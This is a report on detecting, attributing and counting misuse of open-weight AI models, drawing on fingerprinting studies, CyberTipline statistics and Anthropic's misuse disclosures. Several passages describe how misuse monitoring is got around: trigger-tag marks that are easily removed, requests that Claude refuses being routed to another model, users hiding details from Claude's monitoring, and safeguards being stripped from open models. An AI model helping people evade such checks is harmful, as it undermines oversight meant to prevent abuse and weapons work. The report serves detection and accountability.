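OpenAI, an outsider in this case, made this discovery while monitoring its own service. Closed providers may hold similar evidence about other kinds of misuse. For example, any offenders who got a closed chatbot to help them set up local image tools would have left a record with the provider. Other outsiders can't search those logs, so they learn of such cases only if the provider notices and publishes them. The logs also exclude people who never ask a closed model for help.

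### Models on a victim's servers

Google described a newer kind of trace in September 2026, when it reported finding open-weight models running in cloud accounts that intruders had broken into (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026). The intruders used the victims' computing power and kept their prompts away from the monitoring on commercial AI services.

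UNC6508, which Google suspects is an espionage group linked to China, has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. Gizmodo quotes Google as saying that the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", including open models that it can run locally.

When attackers run a model on a compromised network, the victim may have better records than anyone else. Ticong (2026) points out in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that detection depends more on the victim's own security controls. An unfamiliar server, unexplained use of graphics processors or an unexpected bill could reveal the model. Research organisations may overlook these signs because they already use a lot of computing power.

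An investigator working for the victim can examine the affected cloud account with permission, which avoids much of the legal risk of prompting a stranger's exposed server. Files left in the account might identify the model, and any saved prompts might show what the intruders wanted from it.

The press accounts of Google's findings do not name the models or explain what the intruders used them for. Google's doubt seems to be about who the intruders were, and the accounts give no sign that it doubts the models were open-weight. Without the models' names, nobody can tell which developers to notify. Google also publishes its own open-weight models, called Gemma, so it is unclear whether the misused models were Google's or another developer's.

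## Establishing which model was used

An investigator who wants to report misuse of an open-weight model has to identify the model's family (a base model and everything people have made from it) and, if possible, the exact version the offender used. Knowing the family is enough to tell a developer that the finding concerns its product. A model hub needs the exact version, because it can remove only a particular file. Most methods are much better at identifying the family than the version.

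### Metadata in images and model files

Some image generation programs write their settings into each image file. According to the IWF, this metadata can show which models, software and LoRA files someone used to make the picture. It takes seconds to read and can point to an exact model version. A LoRA file can also contain the captions or file names of its training images, which may reveal who its maker wanted it to depict.

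But the IWF warns that people can often remove all of this information. Many websites and messaging apps also remove metadata from uploaded pictures, so its absence doesn't suggest that anyone was trying to hide something. Metadata can also be wrong, because it is ordinary text that anyone can edit, and the user may have made up the model's name. Some programs also record a hash of the model file, which is more useful than a name because renaming the file doesn't change the hash.

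### Network calls

When a program uses a model on someone else's server, a recorded request or the program's code is good evidence of the exact model, as it was for LAMEHUG's use of Qwen.

Recorded calls are less helpful for websites, because a visitor's browser normally exchanges messages only with the operator's server, which then passes the request to the model where the visitor can't see it. The model name in a request is also only a label that the server's owner chose. A large hosting company has little reason to mislabel its models, so the name in a call to one is better evidence than the name in a call to an anonymous server. An operator can also switch models overnight, so investigators need to record when they saw the call.

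### Comparing the weights

Police who seize a computer, or researchers who download a suspicious file from a hub, can compare the weights they find with those of known models. If the file has the same cryptographic hash as a published one, they know exactly which version it is. An altered model's hash won't match, so investigators have to compare its weights with the original's number by number.

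Suppose W₀ is one of the base model's matrices and W is the corresponding matrix in the suspicious file. If the file is a fine-tuned version of the base model, W − W₀ is usually small compared with W₀. The matrices of two separately trained models would not be this close.

LoRA leaves an even clearer trace if someone has merged the add-on into the base model, because D is then the product BA. If B has 16 columns, D has a rank of at most 16, meaning that combinations of 16 rows can reproduce all the others. The difference between two unrelated matrices with 4,096 rows and columns would almost certainly have a rank of 4,096. Compressing the model rounds its weights, which obscures this pattern, but the weights usually still resemble those of the base model.

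*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes inspecting a model's weights as effective, but possible only when the model's files are available. Methods that use only a model's answers are less reliable, because the answers vary from one run to the next. Even with the weights, an investigator can match them to an exact version only if someone has published or kept another copy. A criminal's private fine-tune may clearly derive from Llama yet match no known file.

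### A chatbot's statements about itself

Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it which model it is, but the answer is weak evidence. The operator can tell the model to give a false name, and a model trained on text from other chatbots may repeat the way they describe themselves. This could explain why one of the exposed servers that Censys queried identified itself as ChatGPT.

A model's answer about its identity is more credible if it contradicts the operator's advertising, since a seller who claims to have a proprietary model is unlikely to instruct it to say that it is Grok. A leaked system prompt, like those used to identify Mixtral and Grok, is even stronger evidence.

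### Fingerprints in a language model's answers

Language models differ in how they phrase and organise an answer even when they agree on the facts. Fingerprinting software compares a service's answers with those of known models. The main difficulty is that the system prompt also affects the answers, and outsiders usually can't see it.

*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) reduces this problem by building its tests around the service's own answers. The software sends the same question, on the service's usual topic, to the service and every candidate model. It then gives the candidates the opening of the service's answer and has them continue it. The true model's continuation should be closest to the rest of the service's answer, because a model generally assigns its own text a higher probability than other models do. Finally, the software sends a follow-up question to the service and the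 candidates.

The software scores each pair of answers for similar meaning and shared wording. The wording score is the number of short word sequences found in both answers divided by the number found in either. The software ranks the candidate with the highest total as the most likely match.

Li and colleagues hid 12 models behind 18 system prompts and gave the software 27 candidates. With three starting questions, it ranked the right model first in 80.6% of the 216 tests and among the top five in 92.1%. With one question, it ranked the right model first in 56% to 66%. The method from *Reading Between the Lines* reached 48.1% when its reference answers came from a single general system prompt.

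The software did worse on modified models. Li and colleagues tested two LoRA versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one fine-tuned for code and mathematics and the other for medicine, with six settings each. The software ranked the original Llama model first in eight of the 12 tests and among the top five in 11. Two models is a very small sample, and neither had been altered to stop refusing requests. A correct result also identified only the original model, which could have thousands of other derivatives.

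To handle cases where the true model isn't among the candidates, AdaptPrint can reject them all when the two highest scores are too close. Requiring a wider gap catches more unknown models but also discards more correct identifications. The earlier software that Lin and colleagues used on criminal chatbots could not reject all its candidates. AdaptPrint also assumes that one model answers every question, so it can fail on a service that sends different questions to different models.

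The method's harmless questions are an advantage for outside investigators. A filter for off-topic requests flagged three of the method's 54 questions, compared with 133 of 144 for an older method, so a seller is less likely to notice the test. Query fees were about four cents per service.

### Fingerprints in an image

Image generators leave faint traces in their pictures, much as a camera's sensor leaves its own pattern of noise. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small neural network to recognise these traces. The network divides a picture into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, scores each square for every known generator and averages the scores. It identified the correct generator for 98.9% of the pictures in a test with 25 generators and 95.0% in another with 27.

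To find out what the network was responding to, the researchers added the finest detail from one generator's pictures to real photographs. The more they added, the more often the network attributed the photographs to that generator. The trace therefore lies mainly in fine texture. Finding it does not prove that the generator made the whole picture, because someone may have used the generator to alter a photograph of real abuse.

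These accuracy figures cover only generators that the network had seen in training. *Face-trace* (2026) cautions that a classifier with a fixed list of generators may assign a picture from an unseen generator to one on the list. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) reports that an earlier method correctly classified 93.8% of pictures from known generators. When the test also included unseen generators, that method scored only 61.3 for telling known from unknown, on a scale where guessing would score 50 and perfect separation 100. The paper's own method scored 95.2 in one such test, so classifiers can learn to recognise when a generator is unfamiliar.

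Livne and colleagues repeated their experiment with 17 known generators and 10 unseen ones. Over five random selections, the network averaged 0.875 on a measure that would be 1 if it identified every known generator correctly and rejected all the others. It was worst at rejecting fine-tuned versions of known generators, and assigned them with high confidence to a close relative. This is the error that matters most for open-weight models, because so much of the misuse involves altered copies. An investigator who named the relative would be blaming the wrong model, though reporting only the family would still be correct.

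Classifiers also need regular updates. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) notes that most existing methods have to be retrained before they can recognise a new generator. Livne and colleagues added ten generators to their classifier in about two minutes by retraining only its last layer. The classifier then recognised 85.1% of pictures from the new generators, while its accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%.

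Pictures that hotlines and police receive are also in worse condition than those in most tests. In *ImageAttributionBench*, Mou, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 13 methods on pictures from 31 generators. They then tested the methods on pictures they had compressed, blurred or shrunk, and on subjects absent from the training pictures.

| Test pictures | Average of 13 methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|
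| Clean, familiar subjects | 90.4% | 97.5% |
| Degraded, familiar subjects | 47.3% | 90.0% |
| Clean, new subjects | 45.6% | 71.3% |
| Degraded, new subjects | 24.2% | 49.4% |

Guessing would be right about 3% of the time, so even the lowest average shows that some of the trace survives. But a different method was most accurate in each row. The method that was most accurate on degraded pictures was right for 90.0% of them, but for only 39.8% of clean pictures of new subjects.

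Abuse imagery often combines both problems. The pictures may have passed through several websites that compressed them, and the subject would be new to most classifiers because few researchers could lawfully train one on such material. But the test with new subjects was unusually hard, because Mou and colleagues trained each method on one subject, such as cats' faces, and then tested it on nine others. A classifier trained on a wide range of lawful pictures would probably do better on abuse imagery than these figures suggest, but probably still fall short of 90%.

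### Telling a base model from its derivatives

Dayal, Garg and Sen (2026), in *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion*, tried to identify the exact version of a model that had made a picture. They generated 140,000 pictures with SDXL, an open-weight image generator, and nine models fine-tuned from it. Their software identified the right model for 99.03% of pictures when the prompts resembled those in its training set, and for 88.55% when they did not. For one photorealistic model, accuracy on dissimilar prompts was only 70.5%.

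The drop seems to happen partly because the software relies on fine-tuned models' recognisable styles. Software that judged only a picture's style was right 87.6% of the time on the familiar prompts. A prompt can push a model out of its usual style, for example by asking an anime model for a photograph, leaving only the fainter traces to identify it.

The software also had to choose among only ten versions. Civitai alone has had thousands of SDXL derivatives, and a classifier that covered all of them would have to distinguish many near-copies. Users can combine several LoRA files to make one picture, which none of these studies tested.

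*Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that estimates whether an online service runs a given base model, a LoRA adaptation of it or something unrelated. The test does not need a list of versions. An auditor has the service generate about 1,000 pictures from one prompt. For each picture, the software estimates how many independent ways similar pictures from the service differ. The spread of these estimates is the service's signature, and the software checks whether it is further from the base model's signatures than chance would explain.

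Cheung and colleagues tested five LoRA adaptations of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and five unrelated models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.855 for separating the adaptations from unrelated models and 1.000 for separating the base model from its adaptations. At the chosen cut-off, however, it misclassified an adaptation trained on satellite pictures as unrelated to the base model and one trained on photographs of food as unmodified.

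The test does not identify which adaptation was used, and it needs a live service, so it cannot be used on a single picture from a forum. It also raises a legal problem if the suspicion concerns child abuse imagery. To separate a base model from its adaptations, the auditor uses a prompt that describes the kind of picture that caused suspicion, and in this case would be asking for 1,000 illegal pictures. The test for family membership carries less risk because it uses an ordinary caption from the base model's training data.

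### How often a positive result is right

How far investigators can trust a test's result depends on both the test's accuracy and the share of the tested pictures that came from the model. Suppose a test catches 90% of the pictures from model X and wrongly flags 5% of all other pictures. A hotline runs it on 1,000 pictures, of which 100 came from X. The test flags 90 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. Of the 135 flagged pictures, 90 came from X, so a positive result is right about two times in three.

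In general, if the test catches a share *s* of the pictures from X, wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, and X made a share *p* of the whole collection, then

probability that a flagged picture came from X = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A positive result from the same test would be right about 15% of the time if X made only 1% of the pictures, and about 95% of the time if X made half of them. A result that implicates a rarely used model therefore needs more supporting evidence than one that implicates a popular model. Investigators seldom know *p*, and the values of *s* and *f* measured in a clean test may not apply to compressed pictures of an unfamiliar subject.

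A second, independent piece of evidence helps a great deal. Before the test, the odds that a picture in the example came from X are 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, which makes them 2 to 1. Another independent positive result with the same error rates would raise them to 36 to 1, or about 97%. But running the same classifier on a second picture from the same offender isn't independent evidence, because whatever caused an error the first time may cause it again. Metadata or a seized file would be better.

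An unreliable test can still give a good estimate for a whole collection. In the example, the test would flag 13.5% of the hotline's pictures. If the hotline knows the test's error rates, it can calculate the true share of pictures from X as (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 10%, without knowing which of the flagged pictures came from X.

### Marks that developers could plant

Developers could make identification easier by planting a mark in a model before they release it. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (Aremu, Baser and colleagues, 2026) examines marks that are supposed to appear only when someone misuses a language model. The trigger is a kind of misuse, such as writing a phishing email, and the tag is a signal in the text that a detector can find. The model still writes the email, but a company that filters email could use the detector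 to flag it and learn which model produced it.

In one design, a monitor checks whether the model is producing something harmful. If so, the software that runs the model uses a secret key to choose certain words slightly more often. If the key marks half of all words as favoured, a 200-word text would normally contain about 100 of them, give or take about seven, and 140 would be almost impossible by chance. Other readers won't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured words.

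The other design puts the mark in the weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples until it adds the signal by itself whenever it writes the targeted kind of text. The signal can be a particular character or a statistical pattern that only a detector can find. This design suits open-weight models better because the download includes the mark.

Aremu and colleagues found that current versions of both designs do not withstand deliberate removal. Investigators might still catch people who don't know about the marks or don't bother to remove them. Finding a mark would be useful evidence if the detector rarely flags unmarked text, but not finding one wouldn't rule a model out. Developers have also already released many models without marks. To check for a mark, outside investigators would need the detector or a developer willing to run it for them.

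### A scale of confidence

Sophos had "low confidence" that one criminal chatbot ran on Qwen, and Recorded Future said CopyCop "likely" used models based on Llama 3. Readers can't easily compare these phrases without knowing what evidence each one requires. The scale below lists the evidence needed for each term, and rates the model family and the exact version separately.

| Confidence | Evidence for the family | Evidence for the exact version | Wording |
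|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Weights that clearly derive from a known base model | Weights with the same hash as a published file | "ran on" |
| High | Working code or a recorded call that names a model at a known hosting company | The same, if the name refers to a single version | "very probably ran on" |
| Moderate | A hidden system prompt that names the model, or a fingerprint that repeated tests support and that allows for unknown models | Image metadata with a hash that matches a published file | "probably ran on" |
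| Low | A single fingerprint result, or the chatbot's own statement | A classifier's choice from a short list of versions | "may have run on" |
| None | The seller's advertising alone | The popularity of a version, or a family match alone | "unknown" |

Two independent kinds of evidence can justify raising the confidence level by one, but only a copy of the weights justifies "confirmed". Confidence in the version cannot exceed confidence in the family, because every version of Llama is a Llama model.

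On this scale, Simonovich's finding that one of WormGPT's successors ran on Mixtral rates "probably" for the model family and "unknown" for the version. The family rating is one level below the "high confidence" he expressed. The two versions of Llama 3 that Recorded Future named also rate "unknown", because it chose them mainly for their popularity. A high rating applies only to the model's identity. ESET correctly identified the model in PromptLock, but the program turned out to be a university prototype.

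An investigator can put both ratings in one sentence, such as "The service very probably ran on a model from the Llama 3 family, but the exact version is unknown." Meta could act on that, but a model hub would still not know which file to examine.

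## Estimating how much misuse goes unseen

Investigators who have traced a harmful image or chatbot to a particular model still don't know how many similar cases remain undiscovered. Most of their totals are lower bounds, and the shortfall depends largely on where and how long they looked. Some are too high because they include things that aren't misuse.

### How search effort changes a count

The IWF says its total for AI-generated abuse videos depends partly on where its analysts look and on what the public reports. If analysts spent twice as long on the sites where people post these videos, the total could rise even if nobody had made more.

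A count can be written as C = N × p, where N is the number of cases that exist and p is the share that investigators find. The change between two years is then

C₂ ÷ C₁ = (N₂ ÷ N₁) × (p₂ ÷ p₁).

Suppose 20,000 illegal videos exist in each of two years. If analysts find 5% of them in the first year and 10% in the second, their count rises from 1,000 to 2,000. Readers see only the counts, so they may conclude that the problem has doubled.

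American figures on child sex trafficking show how large this effect can be. Online companies report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. They sent 8,480 reports about trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). A 2024 law made such reports compulsory. NCMEC attributes the twelvefold rise to the law and thinks the new figure is more realistic. The two totals can't show whether trafficking also became more common.

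A very large rise is harder to explain this way. The IWF's count of AI videos grew about 265-fold between 2024 and 2025. If the number of videos online had stayed the same, analysts would have had to find about 265 times as large a share of them, so much of the rise was probably real. By contrast, a change in where analysts searched could easily explain the 15% rise in AI images and videos combined.

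Investigators can reduce the problem by repeating a search on the same sites for the same number of hours. But offenders may have moved to other sites before the search is repeated, as users did when Civitai banned models of real people.

### The CyberTipline's 1.5 million reports

A count is a lower bound only if every item in it is genuine and counted once. The CyberTipline's figures on generative AI did not meet the first condition. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Not all of these were reports of AI-generated abuse imagery, so the 22-fold rise from 2024 to 2025 does not show that the problem grew that much.

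Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data it had gathered to train AI models. The company told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon had compared files with hashes of known abuse images of real victims, and had deliberately set a loose matching threshold, which it said "yields a high percentage of false positives". Many of the reports may therefore not have concerned abuse imagery.

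The misunderstanding arose from a single box on the reporting form, labelled "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed companies about how they used the box, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that a tick could mean a new AI-generated image, a written request for one, a known abuse image that someone had uploaded to an AI tool, or a known image in training data.

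In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. At least 78% of those reports did not involve AI-generated images, because Amazon had sent 380,000 of them and none of Amazon's did. The press release for a US Senate bill cited the article as evidence that such material was spreading at an alarming rate. The public did not learn what Amazon's reports contained until January 2026, when Bloomberg published an investigation.

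Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the information needed to act on them, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only a week before her letter. Both accounts may be true, since a report can lack detail without being a false match. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

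NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 2025 reports:

| What the reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse images in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse images in other companies' training data | over 12,000 |
| Users who used AI on an abuse file, with no text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and prompted a tool for abuse imagery | over 30,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI CSAM | over 7,000 |
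| Other exploitation, for example through chats | over 3,000 |
| A link to generative AI, but unclear what kind | over 133,000 |

The rows below Amazon's add up to about 330,000, but subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million from the total of 1.5 million leaves 400,000. Rounding could explain the gap if Amazon's true total was nearly 1.2 million.

Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated abuse imagery were "very low-volume", but she wrote two months before the breakdown of the 1.5 million reports appeared. The breakdown supports her if one counts only reports of users who generated or possessed such imagery, which make up about 0.5% of the total. NCMEC prefers a broader figure of more than 182,000 reports in which offenders possessed, generated or tried to generate AI CSAM. About four-fifths of these concern people who used an AI tool on an existing abuse file without a text prompt. These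 reports are evidence of a serious offence, but the tool may not have produced a new image.

The 2024 total may have the same flaw. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports of all kinds that year. If it ticked the box on every one, those reports made up 46% of the 67,000. Kamachee and colleagues cite the rise from 4,700 to 67,000 as evidence that misuse surged after 2022, although they note that the reports also cover matters such as grooming guides.

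Company labels in CyberTipline reports also undercount AI-generated files. Companies have been able to mark individual files as AI-generated since October 2023, but had marked about 11,000 by the end of 2025. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000, about 14 times as many.

None of these figures measures how much of the misuse involved open-weight models. Companies submitted 99% of CyberTipline reports in 2025, mostly about activity on their own services. A picture someone makes on a home computer usually enters the database only if that person uploads it to a service that detects it.

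### Estimating the total from two searches

Investigators can estimate some of what they have missed by comparing two searches. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two teams search for models adapted to make sexual deepfakes. Team A finds 200 and Team B finds 150, with 30 models on both lists. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Team A has therefore found 30 of Team B's 150 models, or 20%. If Team B's models are a fair sample of all such models, Team A has found about 20% of the total, which must be about 200 ÷ 0.20 = 1,000. In general,

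estimated total = (first count × second count) ÷ number in common = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000.

Together, the teams have found 320 different models (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 remain unseen.

The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. If exactly 1,000 models exist, the overlap could easily fall anywhere from about 21 to 39 by chance. An overlap of 21 would give an estimate of about 1,430, and one of 39 would give about 770.

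Shared search methods cause a more serious error. Suppose that only 400 of the 1,000 models have an obvious word such as "nude" in their descriptions, and both teams search for such words. Team A finds 200 of those 400 models, and Team B finds 150. Because Team A found half of the 400, it should also have found about half of Team B's models. With 75 models in common, the estimate is 200 × 150 ÷ 75 = 400. The teams would conclude that they had found most of the models, even though their searches could not have found the other 600.

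Lin and colleagues and 10a Labs each made a large count of uncensored language models on Hugging Face. Someone with both lists could estimate the total from the number of models that appear on both. The estimate would probably be too low, because both teams relied mainly on keyword searches and so would tend to miss the same models.

The two searches of LAION-5B are an extreme case because LAION used hashes that Thiel had supplied. Thiel's search produced 1,008 validated images, and LAION's later search matched 2,236 links that included all of them. The formula gives 1,008 × 2,236 ÷ 1,008 = 2,236, which would mean that LAION had missed nothing. Because of the shared hashes, however, the complete overlap can't be used to estimate how many images both searches missed.

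Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If a hub deletes half of Team A's 200 models before Team B starts, Team B will search the remaining 900 and find only about 17 of Team A's models, which raises the estimate to about 1,800. The estimate also rises if uploaders rename their models and the teams fail to recognise them. Comparing file hashes would catch a renamed copy but not a compressed one.

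A third independent search would help the teams detect some of these errors. But capture-recapture cannot estimate how many models offenders keep to themselves, because a model that was never posted has no chance of appearing in any search of public websites. The 1,000 in the example is therefore an estimate only of the models that people could find.

### How long misuse takes to come to light

Some misuse is missing from the totals only because nobody has reported it yet. The delay has two parts, the time from a model's release to its first known misuse and the time from that misuse to publication.

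TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* dates the advertisement for the chatbot that probably ran on Mixtral to 26 October 2024. Simonovich published his findings nearly eight months later, on 17 June 2025. Apostol (2025), in *New WormGPT Variants ‘keanu-WormGPT’ and ‘xzin0vich-WormGPT’ Rely on Grok and Mixtral*, dates GPT-J, the model reportedly behind the original WormGPT, to 2021.

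| Model and case | Release | First known misuse | Publication | Release to misuse | Misuse to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, WormGPT | June 2021 | June 2023 | July 2023 | 2 years | about 1 month |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x, sexual deepfakes | August 2022 | within months | 2023 or earlier | months | unclear |
| Mixtral, a later WormGPT | December 2023 | October 2024 | June 2025 | about 10 months | nearly 8 months |
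| Qwen2.5-Coder, LAMEHUG | November 2024 | July 2025 | July 2025 | about 8 months | under 1 month |

The dates for Stable Diffusion are vague because many people misused it at about the same time. Kamachee and colleagues write that communities devoted to non-consensual imagery formed within months of the model's release, but they do not say when the first one formed.

"First known misuse" is the earliest date for the case in the table, but other people may have misused the same model before then. If someone was already running a criminal chatbot on Mixtral in April 2024, for example, the delay from release to first misuse would be four months instead of ten, and the delay from first misuse to publication would be fourteen months instead of eight. The table therefore tends to overstate how long criminals take to adopt a model and understate how long outsiders take to notice.

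The two-year gap for GPT-J is a poor guide to newer models, since offenders began using the open video models of 2025 almost immediately. WormGPT was also discovered unusually quickly because its seller advertised it openly.

Four cases are too few for a useful average, and the average would probably be too short anyway, because the table can't include misuse that nobody has published yet. Some of that misuse may already have gone unnoticed for years.

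Recent totals are the least complete because cases take time to come to light. If half of all cases take more than eight months to come to light, a count of cases that began eight months ago includes only half of those that will eventually be known. An apparent fall in misuse over the past few months may therefore disappear as investigators publish more reports.

### Misuse that leaves no public trace

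Waiting longer does not help outsiders discover misuse that leaves nothing for them to find. A deepfake has to reach someone to humiliate its victim, and malware has to reach a victim's computer. But someone who uses a model to get technical advice, plan an attack or summarise research on a weapon can read the answer and delete the conversation. If an attack followed, investigators might not learn about the model unless they recovered the attacker's computer.

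Closed providers can see some of this use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of this kind from its own platform.

One case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The application described the work as civilian, but it would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' location, and its developer had added a feature that sent a competitor's model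 the requests that Claude would refuse.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers had restricted this work to its weakest models, and the company judged that those models had provided mainly clerical help. In a third case, a customer of a company that resold access to Claude took about an hour to write a whole grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two cases concerned research on toxins and venoms. In one of them, the researcher told Claude to keep progress reports vague about which toxins and viral proteins the work involved.

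An outsider would have had little chance of finding any of these cases. The grant applications were private documents, and even a published paper might not mention Claude. CBS News notes that Anthropic could make the disclosure partly because Claude is a closed model.

The five cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. The same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The company banned at least some of the accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* applies to these cases a sentence that Anthropic wrote about laboratory evaluations, which makes them sound like a test of Claude's abilities. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement because the company withheld the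 names of the scientists, institutions and countries. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that monitoring works, although its report also describes several ways users got around it.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science". The search did not cover Claude's other users, so the number of concerning projects on the platform could be much higher.

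A closed provider's totals also depend on search effort. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. The count includes only accounts that its software or investigators noticed. Anthropic also could not see the content of the chikungunya platform's requests to Claude, because they came through a service with zero data retention, and it could not follow the requests that went to other companies' models.

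Two other cases in Anthropic's report show the limits of what a closed provider can see. A consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so banning the consultant from Claude did not stop the surveillance. In China, a military researcher connected targeting software built with Claude to a model on an internal network. Anthropic learned of the local models only because the same people also used Claude. The report does not name the models, but they were probably open-weight because their users could run them on their own systems.

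### What the absence of cases can show

Investigators have published no comparable set of cases in which scientists used open-weight models for dangerous biological research. The more likely investigators would have been to find such use, the stronger the evidence that it isn't occurring.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a certain kind of misuse is happening or not. If investigators would find it 90% of the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate from 50% to about 9%. If they would find it only 2% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 49.5%. The general rule is

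odds after silence = odds before × (1 − *d*),

where *d* is the chance that investigators would have found and published the misuse if it existed. The rule assumes that they would not report misuse that hadn't happened.

Finding no cases can also suggest an upper limit on how many exist. If *k* cases exist and investigators have a chance *q* of finding each one independently, the chance that they find none is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With a 50% chance of finding each case, they would miss all of five cases only about 3% of the time, so finding none would be good evidence that there were fewer than five. With a 2% chance, they would miss all of 100 cases about 13% of the time, and all of 150 about 5% of the time.

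Nobody has measured *q* for private requests for technical advice, but it is probably very low when the model runs offline. It is higher for abuse imagery that people share on forums, because hotlines search for it. If hotlines never found images from a widely used generator, that would be some evidence that offenders weren't using it much, provided that analysts could identify which model had made an image.

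A lack of reported misuse is not evidence of hidden misuse, either. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then make, test and release a biological agent. Many people who ask a model dangerous questions may therefore never cause any harm. But her team also found that removing safeguards from capable open-weight models was cheap and easy, so a refusal may not stop someone determined to get an answer.

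Simply scaling up Anthropic's cases wouldn't give a reliable estimate of unseen open-weight misuse. Claude's users have to accept monitoring or find ways around it, so people with something to hide have more reason to choose a local model. Concerning requests could therefore make up a larger share of private open-weight use than of Claude's traffic. But some researchers go to considerable trouble to reach Claude, which suggests they find it more useful than the models they can run themselves. Without a sample of private conversations, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

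## Reporting a finding to someone who can act

Outside investigators can rarely stop the misuse they find. They have to tell someone who can remove a file, close an account, cut off payments or make an arrest, and few recipients can do more than one of these. An investigator who finds a model trained to depict an abuse victim may need a hub to take it down and the police to look for its maker.

### Developers

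The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own copies, warn companies that host the model, ask a hub to remove versions that break the licence, and change the next release, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can also cut off a misuser's access. After tracing two successors of WormGPT to Grok and Mixtral, Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise the seller's system prompt and cancel the API keys, though he expected a "cat-and-mouse game". Mistral cannot do this when a seller runs Mixtral on a private server. The Record repeatedly asked both companies for comment in 2025, and neither replied.

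Reuters had a little more success in January 2026, when it reported on the exposed servers that SentinelLABS and Censys had found. According to the text carried by Newsmax, Meta declined to answer questions about developers' responsibility for misuse and how people might report concerns, but pointed to its protection tools and its guide to responsible use. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft said that the company tests models before release for the risks of self-hosted and internet-exposed use, and monitors for patterns of misuse. Google and Ollama did not respond.

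A company that won't talk to a journalist may still act on a report. Meta's acceptable use policies for several versions of Llama list an email address for reporting violations, though the spokesperson did not discuss it. Meta does not appear to publish what it does with the reports, and an investigator who sends one can't expect to learn the result.

Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that developers are not responsible for every misuse of their models but have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms. A well-documented report makes it harder for a developer to claim later that a similar case was unforeseeable.

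### Model hubs

A hub can remove a file quickly once its staff know about it. Two cases from autumn 2026 suggest that Hugging Face depends heavily on outsiders to alert its staff. On 16 October, Aikido Security found 42 phishing pages on the site and reported them the same day. All 42 were offline by 29 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands*. Twenty-three had been there for more than a year.

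In the other case, attackers had modified five language models, some of them advertised as uncensored, to harm their users. Some of the files hid a program that could steal passwords. In *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, 黃 (2026) dates the attackers' final change to 26 November and says Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, after receiving a report. Downloads rose from 2,428 on 27 November to 2,807 by the time the models were removed, so even a short delay gave the attackers several hundred more chances to infect someone.

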